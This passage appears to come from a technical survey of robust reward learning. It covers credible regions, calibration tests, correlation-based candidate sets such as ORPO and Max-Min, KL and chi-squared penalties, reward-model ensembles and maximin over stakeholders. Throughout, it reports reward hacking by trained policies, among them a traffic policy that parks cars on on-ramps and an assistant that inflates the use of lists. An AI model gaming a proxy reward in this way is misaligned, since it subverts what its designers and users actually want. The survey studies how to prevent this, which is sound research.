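| 2 | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 1.64 |

With ten features, the chance that the policy's true value falls below the region's bound is about one in 100,000, although the designer asked for 5%.

Petrik and Russell found the same pattern in a test with one action and five possible next states worth 1 to 5. They aimed for bounds that would be wrong 5% of the time. Over 200 simulated datasets, bounds from ordinary regions were never wrong, while bounds from a set tailored to the values of the five states were wrong about 5% of the time. For problems with many states, their method starts with a set that gives safe bounds for a few likely value functions, finds the best policy for that set, and enlarges the set if the policy's bound isn't yet safe. In two such problems even these bounds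 were never wrong, so the method was still more cautious than the designer asked for.

The AI can also skip the set and calculate each policy's *value at risk*, which is the value the policy reaches with 95% probability. With an exact posterior, the 95% still holds after the AI picks the policy with the highest value at risk, because picking it adds no evidence about the true objective. The garden AI went wrong by relying on a small sample. In the four-objective example, the value at risk is −2 for Bold, 1 for Careful and 0 for Nothing, so the AI picks Careful.

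*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* objects to this rule because finding the best policy under it is NP-hard and because it ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. Even if Careful scored −1,000 under u4 instead of −1, the AI would still pick it. The paper instead uses the *conditional value at risk*, the average score over the worst cases, and balances it against the average over the whole posterior. At the 95% level, the average over the worst 5% is −4.4 for Bold, −0.2 for Careful and 0 for Nothing, so an AI that used only this measure would pick Nothing.

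### When the model of the person is wrong

All these probabilities depend on the assumed model of human error. Suppose the person who chose ten times between two options really picks the better one only 60% of the time, but the designer sets α at 5, which implies a success rate above 99%. A lead of two choices then makes one objective 22,000 times as likely as the other. About 17% of the time, the person picks the worse option at least six times out of ten, and a 99% region then leaves out the true objective. Raising the level to 99.9% doesn't help, because the AI gives the wrong objective a probability of more than 99.99%. With the correct α, about 0.4, even ten identical choices would leave both objectives in a 99% region.

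*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed rationality α rises. In its simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, overestimating rationality was more harmful than underestimating it. A designer who is unsure how rational the human is should therefore choose a low α, even though this makes the set of objectives larger and the AI more cautious.

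More data would correct the error in the two-option example, because the person chooses the better option more often than not, but it wouldn't correct a systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and so goes to a nearby reward without noticing one farther away. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, and each repetition makes it more certain. In the paper's simulations, modeling people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did. When the AI knew the type of bias, the bias sometimes made the person's reward easier to infer.

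*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if a model can't explain what people do when their reward is known, an AI can't use it to work out the correct reward from their behaviour.

It is less clear how wrong the model has to be before it causes trouble. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a model very close to the truth can still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the most likely reward. But it gives conditions under which a better model always produces a better estimate, and in simulations with several common biases, small errors in the model did little harm. One of Ramachandran and Amir's simulated demonstrators planned only a limited number of steps ahead, contrary to their assumptions, and their method still recovered its reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier method.

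A designer with several plausible models of the person can build a credible region under each and take the union. If any one of the models is right, the union contains the true objective with at least the chosen probability, though the set is larger.

### Calibration tests

A posterior is *calibrated* if its 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with a simulated demonstrator giving five demonstrations of five steps in each. The 90% intervals for each state's reward contained the true value 88.8% of the time for ValueWalk, a slow sampling method, 90.1% for the paper's own faster approximation, and only 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. AVRIL infers rewards from a single estimate of how good each action is, so it ignores much of the uncertainty.

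AVRIL's posterior also led to poor behaviour. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, planning with the posterior's average reward scored −22. Planning for the worst 10% of the posterior raised the score to 37, so some caution helped even though the posterior was badly wrong.

The demonstrators in this study followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the test checks the calculation but not the model of the person. It also checks the interval for each state separately. If the errors in the 64 states were independent, 90% intervals would contain the whole true reward function only about 0.1% of the time, so a designer can't treat the combined single-state intervals as a 90% region.

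Researchers can't observe a person's reward function, so in studies of language models they test predictions of people's choices instead. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. One puts a bell-curve prior on the weights of the model's last layer and updates it using human comparisons. On a standard test set, the predicted probabilities of human preferences were off by less than 0.1 on average for every method, and the error in the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The second figure is less informative, because a bound counts as wrong only if the observed frequency falls outside it, and very wide bounds would therefore score perfectly. No method was consistently the best.

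The usual training method may itself worsen calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that this method records preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence as the same answer. The paper recommends recording the annotator's confidence and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

Intervals that are well calibrated on average can also fail on particular prompts. Intervals with 95% coverage could always be right on 95% of prompts and always wrong on the other 5%, and an AI trained to find high scores may exploit the prompts where they are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves that its intervals approach the promised coverage for each input as the calibration data grow, if the model's estimates of the reward distribution also become accurate. The proof assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution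 as the calibration examples. Training a language model against the reward changes its answers, so the intervals would need new calibration data as training continues.

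## Sets of rewards close to a stated one

A designer who already has a proxy reward can build the candidate set around it by including every reward function close enough to the proxy. This requires a measure of closeness and a limit, but no model of how the designer makes mistakes. Some earlier work on robust planning assumes that the true reward differs from the proxy by at most a fixed amount in every state. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject that limit because, in many realistic cases, the two rewards differ enormously in some states. They require only that the two rewards be correlated in the situations that arise under a reference policy.

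### Correlation under the reference policy

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximise average speed parks cars on the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever park on on-ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic can't be used to predict what happens when a car does.

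The correlation r is an average over state-action pairs, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each pair, with later visits counting for less. If r is 1, the true reward and the proxy agree on every pair the policy visits, except that their zero points and units may differ. Pairs the policy never visits have no weight, so the two rewards can differ there by any amount.

Let μ(s, a) be the share of a new policy's visits that go to action a in state s, and μ0(s, a) the reference policy's share. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far apart the two patterns of visits are:

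χ² = [ sum over s and a of μ(s, a)² / μ0(s, a) ] − 1.

It is 0 if the patterns are the same, and large if the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), maximises

proxy value − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A weaker correlation means a heavier penalty.

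A penalty on differences in visits can catch problems that a penalty on differences in actions would miss. In a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599 for a policy trained without a penalty, −74.8 with a chi-squared penalty on actions and −47.6 with one on visits. The last two figures are for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer would not know which weight that is.

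### The guaranteed gain

Liu and colleagues take the worst case over every reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They scale all the rewards, including the proxy, so that each averages 0 under the reference policy and has a standard deviation of 1 there. This gives the candidates a common zero point and unit. If g is a policy's gain over the reference policy under the proxy, its guaranteed gain is

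r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The formula can be derived by treating each scaled reward as an arrow of length 1 and the change in visits as an arrow of length √χ². The gain under any reward is then √χ² times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The angle A between the change and the proxy satisfies cos A = g/√χ², and the angle B between the proxy and the true reward satisfies cos B = r. In the worst case, the true reward is tilted from the proxy directly away from the change, so the angle between the true reward and the change is A + B. The gain is then √χ² × cos(A + B), which expands to the formula.

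The guaranteed gain is positive exactly when A + B is less than 90 degrees, which means that

g / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left side is at most 1. It has to exceed 0.44 if r is 0.9, and 0.92 if r is 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the gain becomes positive at the same point, but is lower than Liu and colleagues' bound everywhere else.

Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives four answers to a question equally often, and the scaled proxy scores answers 1 and 2 at +1 and answers 3 and 4 at −1. A policy that splits its replies evenly between answers 1 and 2 has g = 1, χ² = 1, a ratio of 1 and a guaranteed gain of r. A policy that always gives answer 1 has the same proxy gain, but its χ² is 3 and its ratio is only 0.58. Its guaranteed gain is 0.28 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, the guaranteed gain falls to −0.90, because the set is larger and contains a reward that scores answer 1 at −0.90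 and answer 2 at 1.70. Always giving answer 1 therefore adds risk without increasing the proxy gain.

Making a change smaller doesn't help it pass the test. An AI that follows the new policy half the time and the reference policy otherwise halves both g and √χ², so their ratio stays the same. If every available change fails the test, the AI's best choice is to keep the reference policy, which has a guaranteed gain of 0.

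If a policy does anything the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and some candidate reward scores the policy arbitrarily badly. Behaviour that is rare under the reference policy is nearly as hard to justify. A chatbot that always gave an answer the reference policy gives once in a million replies would have a √χ² of about 1,000, so even with r at 0.9, the proxy gain would have to exceed 436 standard deviations.

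### Correlation that comes from the prompts

When a chatbot answers many prompts, there may be no change to its answers that passes the worst-case test. The chatbot can choose its answers but not the prompts, and some prompts may be so easy that almost any answer scores well under both the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards will then be correlated even if the proxy is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one.

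If differences between prompts account for at least r² of the proxy's variance, the candidate set includes a reward that depends only on the prompt. Every policy does equally well under that reward, so none has a positive guaranteed gain. The threshold is 81% if r is 0.9 and 16% if r is 0.4. A designer can avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's average score from both rewards before measuring their correlation. A small shift towards each answer in proportion to its remaining proxy score then has a ratio of 1, so it passes for any positive r.

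### Five simulated tests

Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, in the traffic and diabetes simulators and three other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the last setting, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

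They compared Max-Min with ORPO and with a version of ORPO that gives extra training to the network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does. This network had barely learned anything in the original version. The last three columns of the table give each policy's guaranteed gain.

| Test | r | Ratio needed | ORPO | ORPO, extra training | Max-Min |
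|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.95 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.71 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.44 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 0.92 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 0.92 | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |

Max-Min did best in four of the five tests, often by a wide margin. But all the scores are negative, and the reference policy scores 0. A perfect maximin planner would have kept the reference policy, which does better in the worst case than any of these policies. In the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tests, training started from the reference policy, so by this measure it made the policy worse. The language model came closest. It needed a ratio of 0.92, and its scores imply about 0.87, compared with 0.27 for ORPO.

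Under the true reward, the policies did much better than these worst cases. Max-Min beat the reference policy in all five tests. It gained less true reward than ORPO in the traffic, tomato and language-model tests, and more in the other two. In the language-model test, another baseline, an ensemble of five reward models, gained less than both Max-Min and ORPO.

The worst-case figures also leave out any state-action pair that the reference policy never visited, since including these pairs could make a score arbitrarily low. In the tomato test, ORPO with extra training has the best figure but makes about three times as many visits to such pairs as Max-Min. Counting those visits would put Max-Min ahead only if the lowest possible reward were below about −13,500. In the pandemic and diabetes tests, the network detected no such visits for any policy, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that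 it may have missed some.

### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues trained a policy for each value of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and say they kept the value with the best worst-case score. They say there is no principled way to choose r when the true correlation is unknown. Another difficulty is that their procedure scores each policy against the set used to train it. A higher r makes the test easier, so with perfect training the best guaranteed gain could never fall as r rises. In the traffic test, though, 0.3 scored much better than 0.9, which suggests that the search picked values at which training happened to work. In the tomato test, 0.2 had a better worst-case score (−0.72) than the chosen value of 0.4 (−1.37), although the policy trained at 0.4 earned more true reward and visited unfamiliar states less often.

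The results at other values of r suggest that designers who have to guess r risk choosing a value that works poorly. Not counting the language model, Liu and colleagues trained 36 Max-Min policies, and only 13 earned more true reward than the reference policy.

| Test | Values of r at which Max-Min beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
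| Tomatoes | 0.2 to 0.6 |

All four did worse than the reference policy with r at 0.1, the setting that should give the most cautious policies. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive conservatism, but errors in training, or in estimating how often the policy visits each state, are a more likely explanation. A policy that was merely too conservative would have stayed at the reference policy and matched its score.

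One of their suggestions is to estimate the correlation r from the true rewards of a sample of the reference policy's actions. If 100 independent samples had a correlation of 0.6, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer could use 0.46. Even an exact estimate would apply only to situations the reference policy visits.

### Limiting rewards to known features

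The correlation set contains many rewards that no designer would consider plausible, such as one that heavily penalises a particular combination of speeds on an ordinary stretch of road. Liu and colleagues remove these by assuming that the true reward is a sum of known features with non-negative weights. In the traffic test, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst-case reward can then differ in how much weight it gives each feature, but it can't single out arbitrary states.

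When trained on this smaller set, a version of Max-Min had guaranteed gains on that set of 0.20 in the traffic test and 0.65 in the pandemic test, the only positive guaranteed gains in the study. On the same set, ORPO's guaranteed gains were −0.69 and −2.41, and ordinary Max-Min's were −0.06 and −1.11.

However, the feature lists were wrong. The true traffic reward used commute time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward included political cost. When Liu and colleagues took the worst case over weighted sums of the correct features, the guaranteed gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The least favourable pandemic reward put its largest weight on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy. Ordinary Max-Min doesn't use a feature list, so its scores stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. It therefore did better than the feature-based version in traffic, but still much worse in the pandemic test.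 Under the true reward, the version with the wrong features beat ordinary Max-Min in both tests.

A feature list can also be too short to be useful. Liu and colleagues didn't try the method on the diabetes and language-model rewards because each had a single feature, which left no weights to vary. The diabetes simulator offers many other health measures, but the researchers note that choosing among them takes medical knowledge.

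### Divergence penalties as candidate sets

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise a model for departing from a reference policy, without mentioning a set of rewards. The standard penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the trained model gives an answer with probability π and the reference policy gives it with probability π0, the penalty is the trained model's average of

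c × ln(π/π0),

where c sets the strength. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that a policy trained this way is hedging against an opponent who changes the rewards. The opponent's worst change lowers the reward for each answer by exactly c × ln(π/π0).

Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer 1% of the time, and training raises this to 50%. The worst change to the reward subtracts 3.9c from the flattering answer and adds about 0.7c to the other answers, whose share has fallen from 99% to 50%. This lowers the trained model's average reward by about 1.6c, which is the KL penalty.

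Let Δ be the amount by which a candidate reward lowers the proxy's score for an answer (negative if it raises the score). The set contains every candidate for which the average of e^(Δ/c) over the reference policy's answers is at most 1. Raising c makes the set larger, so a developer who adjusts the penalty also chooses how many rewards to guard against. An answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can lose up to 4.6c points, and an answer it gives once in a million replies can lose up to 13.8c.

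These limits grow slowly as answers become rarer, so the KL penalty gives weak protection against strange text with a high proxy reward. Always giving the one-in-a-million answer would give a KL penalty of 13.8c and a √χ² of about 1,000. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, the true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. That difference is small, but results varied less between runs with the chi-squared penalty.

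The two penalties also differ in that only the chi-squared penalty can guarantee a gain over the reference policy. The KL penalty limits how low the trained model's own score can fall, but the set behind it includes a reward that adds 1,000 points to an answer the reference policy sometimes gives and the trained model never does. Under that reward, the trained model is far worse than the reference policy, even if its penalised score is higher. The chi-squared penalty subtracts λ√χ², which is the most that any change to the proxy with a standard deviation of λ under the reference policy could reduce the gain.

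Engineers who never consider a reference policy may also be using a candidate set. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* gives an AI a bonus for acting unpredictably, which has the same effect as a KL penalty for departing from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that this method optimises a bound on the worst case over a set of changes to the rewards and to how the world responds. In the paper's experiments, the method performed about as well as methods designed for robustness, and sometimes better. But the engineer still has to choose the size of the bonus, and according to the paper the resulting set isn't always simple, which makes it hard to check whether the true reward is inside.

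## Ensembles of learned reward models

A developer can also build a candidate set by fitting several reward models, called an *ensemble*, to human comparisons. The models usually agree about answers like those in the training data and disagree more about unfamiliar ones. The developer treats that disagreement as a sign that the reward is uncertain.

### Building an ensemble and training on it

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model pretrained on general text, gives it a new final layer that outputs a single score, and fine-tunes it on the comparisons. The members of an ensemble differ because the developer varies some part of this process. Varying the fine-tuning seed, which sets the new layer's starting values and the order of the data, takes the least compute. Varying the pretraining seed takes far more, because the developer has to pretrain each base model from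 scratch. The developer can also vary the data, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does by training three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the members' scores for an answer:

mean = (r1 + … + rk) / k

minimum = min { r1, …, rk }

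penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of r1, …, rk.

They call it *worst-case optimisation* to train on the minimum and *uncertainty-weighted optimisation* to train on the penalised mean. Both rules apply to each answer separately, so the minimum here is the stricter, per-answer version.

Unlike the plain mean, the minimum and the penalised mean can pick a different answer when one member's zero point moves. Training comparisons don't fix that zero point, because they reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by training each member to give the two answers in each training pair scores that add up to roughly zero, which puts the member's zero about halfway between the two answers.

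*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the penalised mean approximates a soft minimum over the members, and matches it exactly if the scores are normally distributed. Otherwise it can be too low. If eight of ten members score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With λ = 2, the penalised mean is 1.2 − 2 × 2.56, or about −3.9, which is lower than any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five, the typical error is about 71%.

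### What an ensemble leaves out

An ensemble is an easy way to approximate a candidate set because the developer doesn't have to describe the plausible rewards or calculate a posterior, and can produce another candidate by running an existing training program again. But this gives only a handful of reward functions, whereas Liu and colleagues guard against every reward with a given correlation to the proxy. Each member is also trained to fit the comparisons as well as possible, so the ensemble may contain nothing similar to a reward function that fits slightly less well but is still plausible.

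By the 1/(k + 1) rule, even five reward models drawn independently from a correct posterior would all overrate a policy chosen in advance one time in six. Training the policy against those same five models weakens the guarantee further.

An ensemble also doesn't represent disagreement between people if every member learns from the same pooled comparisons. Five reward models fitted to the college-admissions customers' comparisons would all tend to score information about the Pell Grant low, so taking their minimum wouldn't help the students who need it. Collecting more comparisons from the same customers would make the models agree more closely.

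### How much caution extra members add

Suppose each member's score is an answer's true value plus a bell-curve error with standard deviation s. The lowest score is then below the true value on average, by an amount that depends on the number of members and how correlated their errors are.

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.60s | 0.27s |
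| 5 | 1.16s | 0.82s | 0.37s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.09s | 0.49s |

Each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members and a part specific to that member. If the errors have correlation ρ, the common part has variance ρs² and the specific part has variance (1 − ρ)s². The common part shifts every score equally, so only the specific part can separate the minimum from the mean. Each figure for independent errors is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is 0.32 when ρ is 0.9. Ten members whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 give less caution than three with independent errors.

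Even with independent errors, the gap grows slowly. It takes about 27 members to reach 2s and more than 400 to reach 3s.

Taking the minimum makes a policy more cautious only if members disagree more about some answers than about others, because lowering every answer's score by the same amount wouldn't change which answer wins. Suppose s is 0.2 for a familiar answer and 1 for a strange one, and the strange answer's average score is 0.5 higher. With five independent members, the minimum lowers the familiar answer's score by 0.23 on average and the strange answer's by 1.16, so the familiar answer usually wins. With a correlation of 0.9 between members, it lowers them by only 0.07 and 0.37, and the strange answer stays ahead on average. The developer would need more than 25 such members to put the familiar answer ahead on average.

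Correlation between the models' errors is more harmful when the AI searches for high scores. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of 32 equally good answers. With a single reward model, the winner's score is too high by about 2.1s. With the minimum of five independent models, it is too high by only about 0.1s. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is too high by about 1.6s, because the search finds answers that all five overrate.

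### Early results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The ensembles usually had five members, trained on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds. The members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

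In the first set of tests, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. With 44-million-parameter members, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew when the ensemble selected by its mean score. Coste and colleagues saw no such fall when it selected by the minimum or the penalised mean.

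Most of the improvement in those tests came from using several models, regardless of the rule used to combine them. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalised mean. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the penalised mean, mattered more in reinforcement learning with the weakest reward models, where they reached 57.9% and 59.0%, compared with 50.8% for the mean.

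When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold score. In this setting, the ensemble let the policy move further from its starting point and improve more.

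The penalty limited how much the members came to disagree during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth helped very little.

### Changing the pretraining seed

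Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five base models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. They grouped the resulting 25 reward models for each task and size into ensembles of five.

The 3-billion-parameter models were similarly accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% if they didn't. Good accuracy on familiar data therefore did little to determine which new answers the models would choose.

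A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with summaries taken from the policy without selection. Those chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time, and those chosen by ensembles won more often.

| What differs between members | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

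Changing the pretraining seed helped more than using a cautious rule. In the better ensemble, taking the minimum reward did 1.7 percentage points worse than taking the mean, and 2.4 points worse in a similar test on helpful dialogue. With the 220-million-parameter models, the minimum did 0.6 points better on summaries. This suggests that the minimum is most useful when the individual reward models are poor.

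In one of the reinforcement-learning results, subtracting the standard deviation did more harm. With a KL weight of 0.1 and members that differed only in fine-tuning seed, the larger model gave a score of 1.07 to the policy trained on the ensemble's mean and 0.81 to the policy trained on the mean minus the standard deviation. A single reward model produced 0.79, so the subtraction removed nearly all the benefit of the ensemble. The cautious policy may have scored lower because it stayed closer to its starting point. With different pretraining seeds, the subtraction did not lower the score (0.96 for the mean and 1.00 with the subtraction).

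### Cheaper ensembles and pessimism without one

Five full reward models need about five times the memory of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the memory needed by giving a single network several final layers that each output a score, and using the lowest score. Because the members share almost all their weights, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Another method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), keeps the base model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers.

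Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one reward model to be cautious instead of combining several. They start with an ordinary reward model r and adjust it to make the following sum as small as possible:

[score under r of the answers r would pick − score under r of the reference policy's answers] + β × [error of r in predicting the human comparisons].

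The first part lowers the scores of the answers the model currently favors most. The second part prevents this when it would contradict people's comparisons. Together they approximate the worst case, relative to the reference policy, over reward functions that fit the comparisons well. A smaller β allows worse fits, which has the same effect as enlarging the set of candidate reward functions. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes the AI reject good policies.

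On a summarisation task, picking answers with the adjusted reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then used this reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the training data, yet it generally did as well as or better than standard methods. This is evidence that a KL penalty rules out some good policies, and that a reward model can be cautious without keeping the AI close to its reference policy.

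Staying close to the reference policy can also fail to prevent reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* studies models that first learn from a fixed set of preferences and then train on new answers scored by a reward model. A more conservative first stage made reward hacking worse in the second stage. A developer therefore can't judge the safety of the whole process by how cautious the first stage was.

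### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble gives no protection against a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Training for better summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds rewarded the same habits as the individual members did.

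Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs had moved far from the training data, where all the ensemble members extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Their evaluation may have missed some reward hacking, because the larger reward model had been trained on the same comparisons. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons found more.

A developer can't detect such an error from the members' scores, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove with a simple substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If all five members give long summaries an extra point, long summaries may really be one point better, or all five may be wrong by one point. The scores and the disagreement among members are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer, to tell which is true.

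Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the choice of rule matters. They used five reward models from three families to pick among 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and a disagreement penalty each did so for 13. The best single model did so for 9. The test is too small to rank the rules, partly because the 360-million-parameter model that wrote the answers seldom got one right.

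More capable models don't necessarily make mistakes that are more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Developers can use these judgements as training signals, just as they use scores from reward models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a standard test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

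For averages and votes, k judges with an average error correlation of ρ give as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The three frontier models were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Their lower correlation came with much lower accuracy.

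Of these kinds of variety, combining six frontier models with five open-weight ones helped most, raising the total from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Using frontier models from different companies made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from one company. Adding a copy of a judge trained with a new seed added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge.

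That mixture would be risky under the minimum rule, because a weak judge could block any answer by giving it a low score, even if the other judges would have outvoted it. Even with voting, the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time on the standard test, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second test, about safety, the mixture did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

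Another approach penalises unfamiliar answers directly, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for an answer. The method lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor, which tends to happen when the answer is unlike those in the second network's training data. In the paper's tests, which involved picking the best of many answers, the penalty reduced reward hacking, while a version that didn't use the reward model's features helped little. Such a penalty can catch a strange answer that every reward model in an ensemble overrates, but it also lowers the score of an unfamiliar answer that is better than any in the training data.

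## Lists of stakeholders

A designer who wants the AI to respect disagreement between people can fit a separate objective to each person or group instead of pooling their comparisons. The candidate set then contains one objective for each stakeholder. Maximin picks the policy under which the worst-off stakeholder does best.

### Rawls, Sen and Harsanyi

Philosophers and economists argued about this rule long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended the *difference principle*, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. He thinks they would judge each principle by the worst position it could leave them in, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities to where they will end up and care more about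 avoiding an intolerable life than about gains above a secure minimum.

Rawls's principle is narrower than maximin over objectives. It applies to a society's main institutions, compares people by resources such as income and wealth, and ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A designer who applies maximin to chatbot users' satisfaction scores therefore needs an argument beyond Rawls's.

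The economist Amartya Sen gives a reason that concerns wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing is proportional to income, but a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing as another person from the same income. An AI that maximises total wellbeing would give all the income to the other person. Sen thinks a fair division gives the disabled person the larger share. Maximin gives the disabled person two-thirds of the income, which leaves both equally well off.

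The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment like Rawls's to defend averaging. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the society with the highest average utility, just as a rational person chooses between gambles. He also proved in 1955 that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities if its choices under risk obey the axioms of expected utility and it is indifferent between two options whenever every person is.

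Maximin violates the first assumption. Suppose only one of two patients can have a drug, and it is worth 1 to either of them. The lowest score is 0 whoever gets it. Tossing a coin gives both patients an average score of 1/2, so maximin ranks the toss above both of its possible results. Expected utility doesn't allow this. The economist Peter Diamond replied that society has a good reason to prefer the toss because it gives both patients a fair chance.

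Harsanyi's other objection is that maximin ignores how much each person stands to gain. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because they are worse off.

### What evidence can change

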